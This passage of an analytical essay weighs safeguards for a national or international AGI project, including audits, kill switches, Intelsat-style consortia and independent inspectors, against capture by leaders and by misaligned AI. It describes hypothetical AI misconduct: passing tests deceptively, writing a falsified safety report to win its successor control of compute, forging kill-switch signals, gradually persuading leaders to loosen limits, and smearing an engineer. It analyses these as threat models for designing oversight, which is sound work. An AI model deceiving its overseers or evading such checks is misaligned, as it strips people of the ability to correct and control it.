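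They also want the armed forces to use AI from several independent projects when developing military systems, and to divide command so that no single person controls enough of those systems to stage a coup. Dividing command would do little against a misaligned system that ran in every unit. Using several suppliers would help more, although the experiments suggest that their models would share some faults. If a state project had absorbed every American lab, the armed forces would have no other leading American supplier.

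Another recommendation is to share the most powerful capabilities widely. For example, auditors, safety institutes and legislators from all the major parties would get access to AI that is good at strategy, so that a president could not use it to outwit everyone else. This is sensible protection against a human monopolist, but it could backfire if the AI itself is misaligned. A committee of Congress that used a copy of the ministry's AI to check the ministry would be relying on the system it was supposed to check. The committee would be safer with a different developer's model, even a somewhat weaker one.

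To find secret loyalties, auditors, ideally independent of the project, would examine the model's internals, its training data, the training code and the full history of changes to that code. The change history could expose a conspirator, but not an aim the model acquired by accident. To find an accidental aim, auditors would have to rely mainly on the model's behaviour and internal activity.

Several of the security measures would not catch a fault that arose during training. For example, engineers could take a digital fingerprint of a model's weights immediately after training and store it in several safe places. A mismatch would later show that somebody had altered the weights, but a model that was already faulty when fingerprinted would keep matching.

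Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose training AI systems to obey the law, to refuse to help anyone insert a loyalty into a model, and to alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup. These rules might stop a director from misusing an aligned model, but they would be unreliable in a misaligned one, since its training has already failed to give it the intended aims. A misaligned model might follow the rules only during tests, or report the employees investigating it.

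They recommend one exercise that a state project could easily extend to misalignment. Testers would try to break into the project's systems and plant a loyalty in a model under realistic conditions, to see whether all the safeguards together could stop them. The same testers could secretly swap in a harmless model with a hidden aim known to them, and see whether the auditors, the dissent channel and the board caught it. This would test the institution as well as its tools, and none of the experiments on AI models has tested an institution.

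### More owners or more inspectors

Other proposals would spread ownership beyond one government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that AI progress becomes so fast that the first AGI project in effect governs the world. In that case, it argues, governments should run the project rather than a company, because company boards weren't designed to exercise political power. Having several democracies run it under temporary rules would be better still, since the others could resist if one became authoritarian. The note presents these only as considerations in favour, not as an overall case. It also assumes that developers can align the AI, so it can't show that having more governments would help if alignment failed.

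The model for such a project is Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding.

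Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this arrangement. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would together hold another 15 percent. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what aims to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding countries.

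The founders would have physical and technical powers too. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds agreed. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. The kill switches would also be useful against a misaligned system, but dividing the weights would be less useful, because the project has to decrypt a model to run it.

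The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the separate approval by the founding countries. It also lets companies buy non-voting shares. If companies bought the 23 percent of shares open to later members, and only the remaining shares counted toward the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over the two thirds needed to make even major decisions alone.

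More seriously for capture, the draft treaty names no independent inspectors for the project's own models. Member countries that train large models of their own must accept oversight, but for the project itself the treaty calls for extensive testing and a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that tightens safeguards as models become more capable. Members with two thirds of the votes would have to agree on the policy, but the treaty names no outsider to check that the project follows it. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States would run the project day to day. Its allies would therefore have votes and switches but little independent knowledge of what the AI was doing.

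Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the proposal, acknowledges in its footnotes that the United States might refuse the switches. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The author had also become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because it seemed more likely than before that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

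The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather avoid nationalization. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. An American state project would give no ownership to the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. Under his model, the company could refuse to do what the government wanted, and the government could block the company's plans.

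Shareholders would own the company, but most of them would know less about its models than a junior engineer. A stock-market listing would bring disclosure requirements and whistleblower rules that might help outsiders notice a fault. Bostrom counts these among the drawbacks of a listing and suggests that regulators could waive some of them, or that the company could list its shares somewhere with fewer rules, such as Bermuda. Either change would remove much of what makes a public company easier to inspect. He also offers the option of government representatives inside the company or a board that monitors it continuously, and they would inspect the company in a way that shareholders would not.

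In Bostrom's version of a kill switch, several countries would each send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could stop the AI by withholding their messages. A misaligned system could not keep itself running by blocking a shutdown order. It would have to forge the missing messages, which might be possible for a sufficiently capable system, since unreleased models have already found weaknesses in some encryption.

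Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. It would resemble the F-35 fighter program, which he notes is notorious for delays and high costs. The allies would probably have no votes, but the United States would consult them, and they could withdraw their money, chips or researchers. American officials would therefore have to explain their plans and share evidence about risks, which Belfield thinks would lead to better decisions than a secret hierarchy would.

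He considers an allied project safest, a purely national one less safe, and a private one least safe, but ranks their feasibility in the reverse order. He offers these judgements as a contribution to a debate. His most useful suggestion for preventing capture is a separate International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which could oversee the partnership. Its inspectors would not work for the project or depend on it for promotion. The other international proposals mainly add owners, unless governments adopt Bostrom's optional monitors or add inspectors to Forethought's treaty.

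### When the system writes the safety report

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the risk-monitoring team could use the project's own AI to forecast risks, if the board approves. This is reasonable because AI may soon forecast better than people, but it also shows how several safeguards could fail together.

Suppose the project's current model and its successor both have a hidden drive to obtain computing power. The developers run 400 tests on the successor, and 12 give worrying results. The current model helps write a 300-page safety report, which attributes the 12 results to errors in the testing software and puts the risk of losing control at 0.2 percent, below the board's limit of 1 percent. All five board members read the report carefully and vote to let the successor manage the project's computers.

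Nobody on the board was careless or corrupt. Requiring a supermajority made no difference, because all five votes depended on the same document.

| Safeguard | What happens after the false report |
|---|---|
| Board vote and safety case | Fail, because the members judge the successor by the false evidence |
| Separate risk-monitoring team | Fails, because it relied on the model |
| Internal audit | Works if the auditors rerun tests themselves, but fails if they read the model's summaries |
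| Dissent channel | Works if an engineer has seen the original results and the panel examines them |
| Emergency pause | Works for an hour or so, but a longer pause needs approval from people who have read the report |
| Limit on research speed | Still works, and gives staff time to look at the original results |
| Second developer's model | Works if it sees the original results and does not share the fault |
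| Fingerprint of the weights | Fails, because nobody has altered them |
| Votes by allied governments | Fail if the governments read the same report |
| Allied kill switches | Still work, but nobody has a reason to use them |
| Independent inspectors | Work if they run their own tests |

The safeguards that still work if the model cannot be trusted either let people see the evidence without its help or limit what it can do regardless of what the evidence shows. Auditors would need to repeat only some of the tests. If 12 of 400 tests had worrying results, auditors who reran 40 tests at random on their own computers would have a 72 percent chance of including at least one of the 12. With 100 tests, the chance would be 97 percent. One clearly misreported result would be enough to cast doubt on the whole report.

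This assumes that the successor would behave the same way when the auditors repeated a test. If it recognized tests and behaved well in all 400, the current model would have no bad results to hide, and rerunning the tests would reveal nothing. The project would then depend on strict limits on the successor's access and on people noticing problems in its everyday work.

The damage could also spread to other safeguards. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which is mainly about large groups of interacting AI systems, warns that people or an AI could capture central oversight systems and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. For example, once the board trusted the model's reports, it might let the model help with staff security checks. The model could then report that an engineer who questioned the 12 results might be a spy.

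The board could bar the project's models from selecting, summarizing or explaining evidence about themselves or their successors. People would have to do that work instead, and people at Anthropic already read only a tiny fraction of the AI activity that automated monitors flag. The ban would therefore be practical only if the project also kept its limit on research speed.

### Checks outside the leaders' reach

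The main objection to all these designs is that a project's leaders could undo them once the project became powerful. A director could raise the speed limit, and a president could dismiss board members who voted against him, as President Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025. Hadshar and Davidson wrote that they had seen no plan that would clearly prevent this.

The coup report argues that safeguards could help even if leaders might try to remove them. A government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people might resist abolishing oversight because they would lose influence. Leaders would find it harder to justify removing safeguards that take little of researchers' time. Many officials would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards might prevent most attempts.

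The first replies are stronger when the threat is a misaligned system, and the last is weaker. An honest director, unlike one plotting a coup, has every reason to keep checks that stop an AI from displacing her, so the system would have to persuade her to weaken them. It might recommend a slightly higher speed limit every few months, each time with a plausible estimate of China's progress. But a system with a lasting aim could wait years for an opportunity, whereas an official who never gets an easy one may never think of a coup.

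Checks outside the project are especially valuable because an American president could not cancel a British kill switch or dismiss an international inspector by signing an order. A misaligned system would also have to deceive several governments to defeat these checks. American soldiers could still disconnect the switches in American data centres, or the government could build new data centres without them. But either would visibly breach the agreement, and the allies could respond by shutting down the half of the computing power on their own territory.

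The allies would still need to know when to act. A prime minister in Ottawa with a kill switch but no inspectors would be relying on the same false report as the board in Washington. The inspectors and switches would also have to be in place before the project became powerful, and international agreements take time. Negotiators took about two years to set up Intelsat under temporary rules, and almost four more, starting in 1969, to bring permanent rules into force. A government that feared China was months behind would probably start its project before negotiating.
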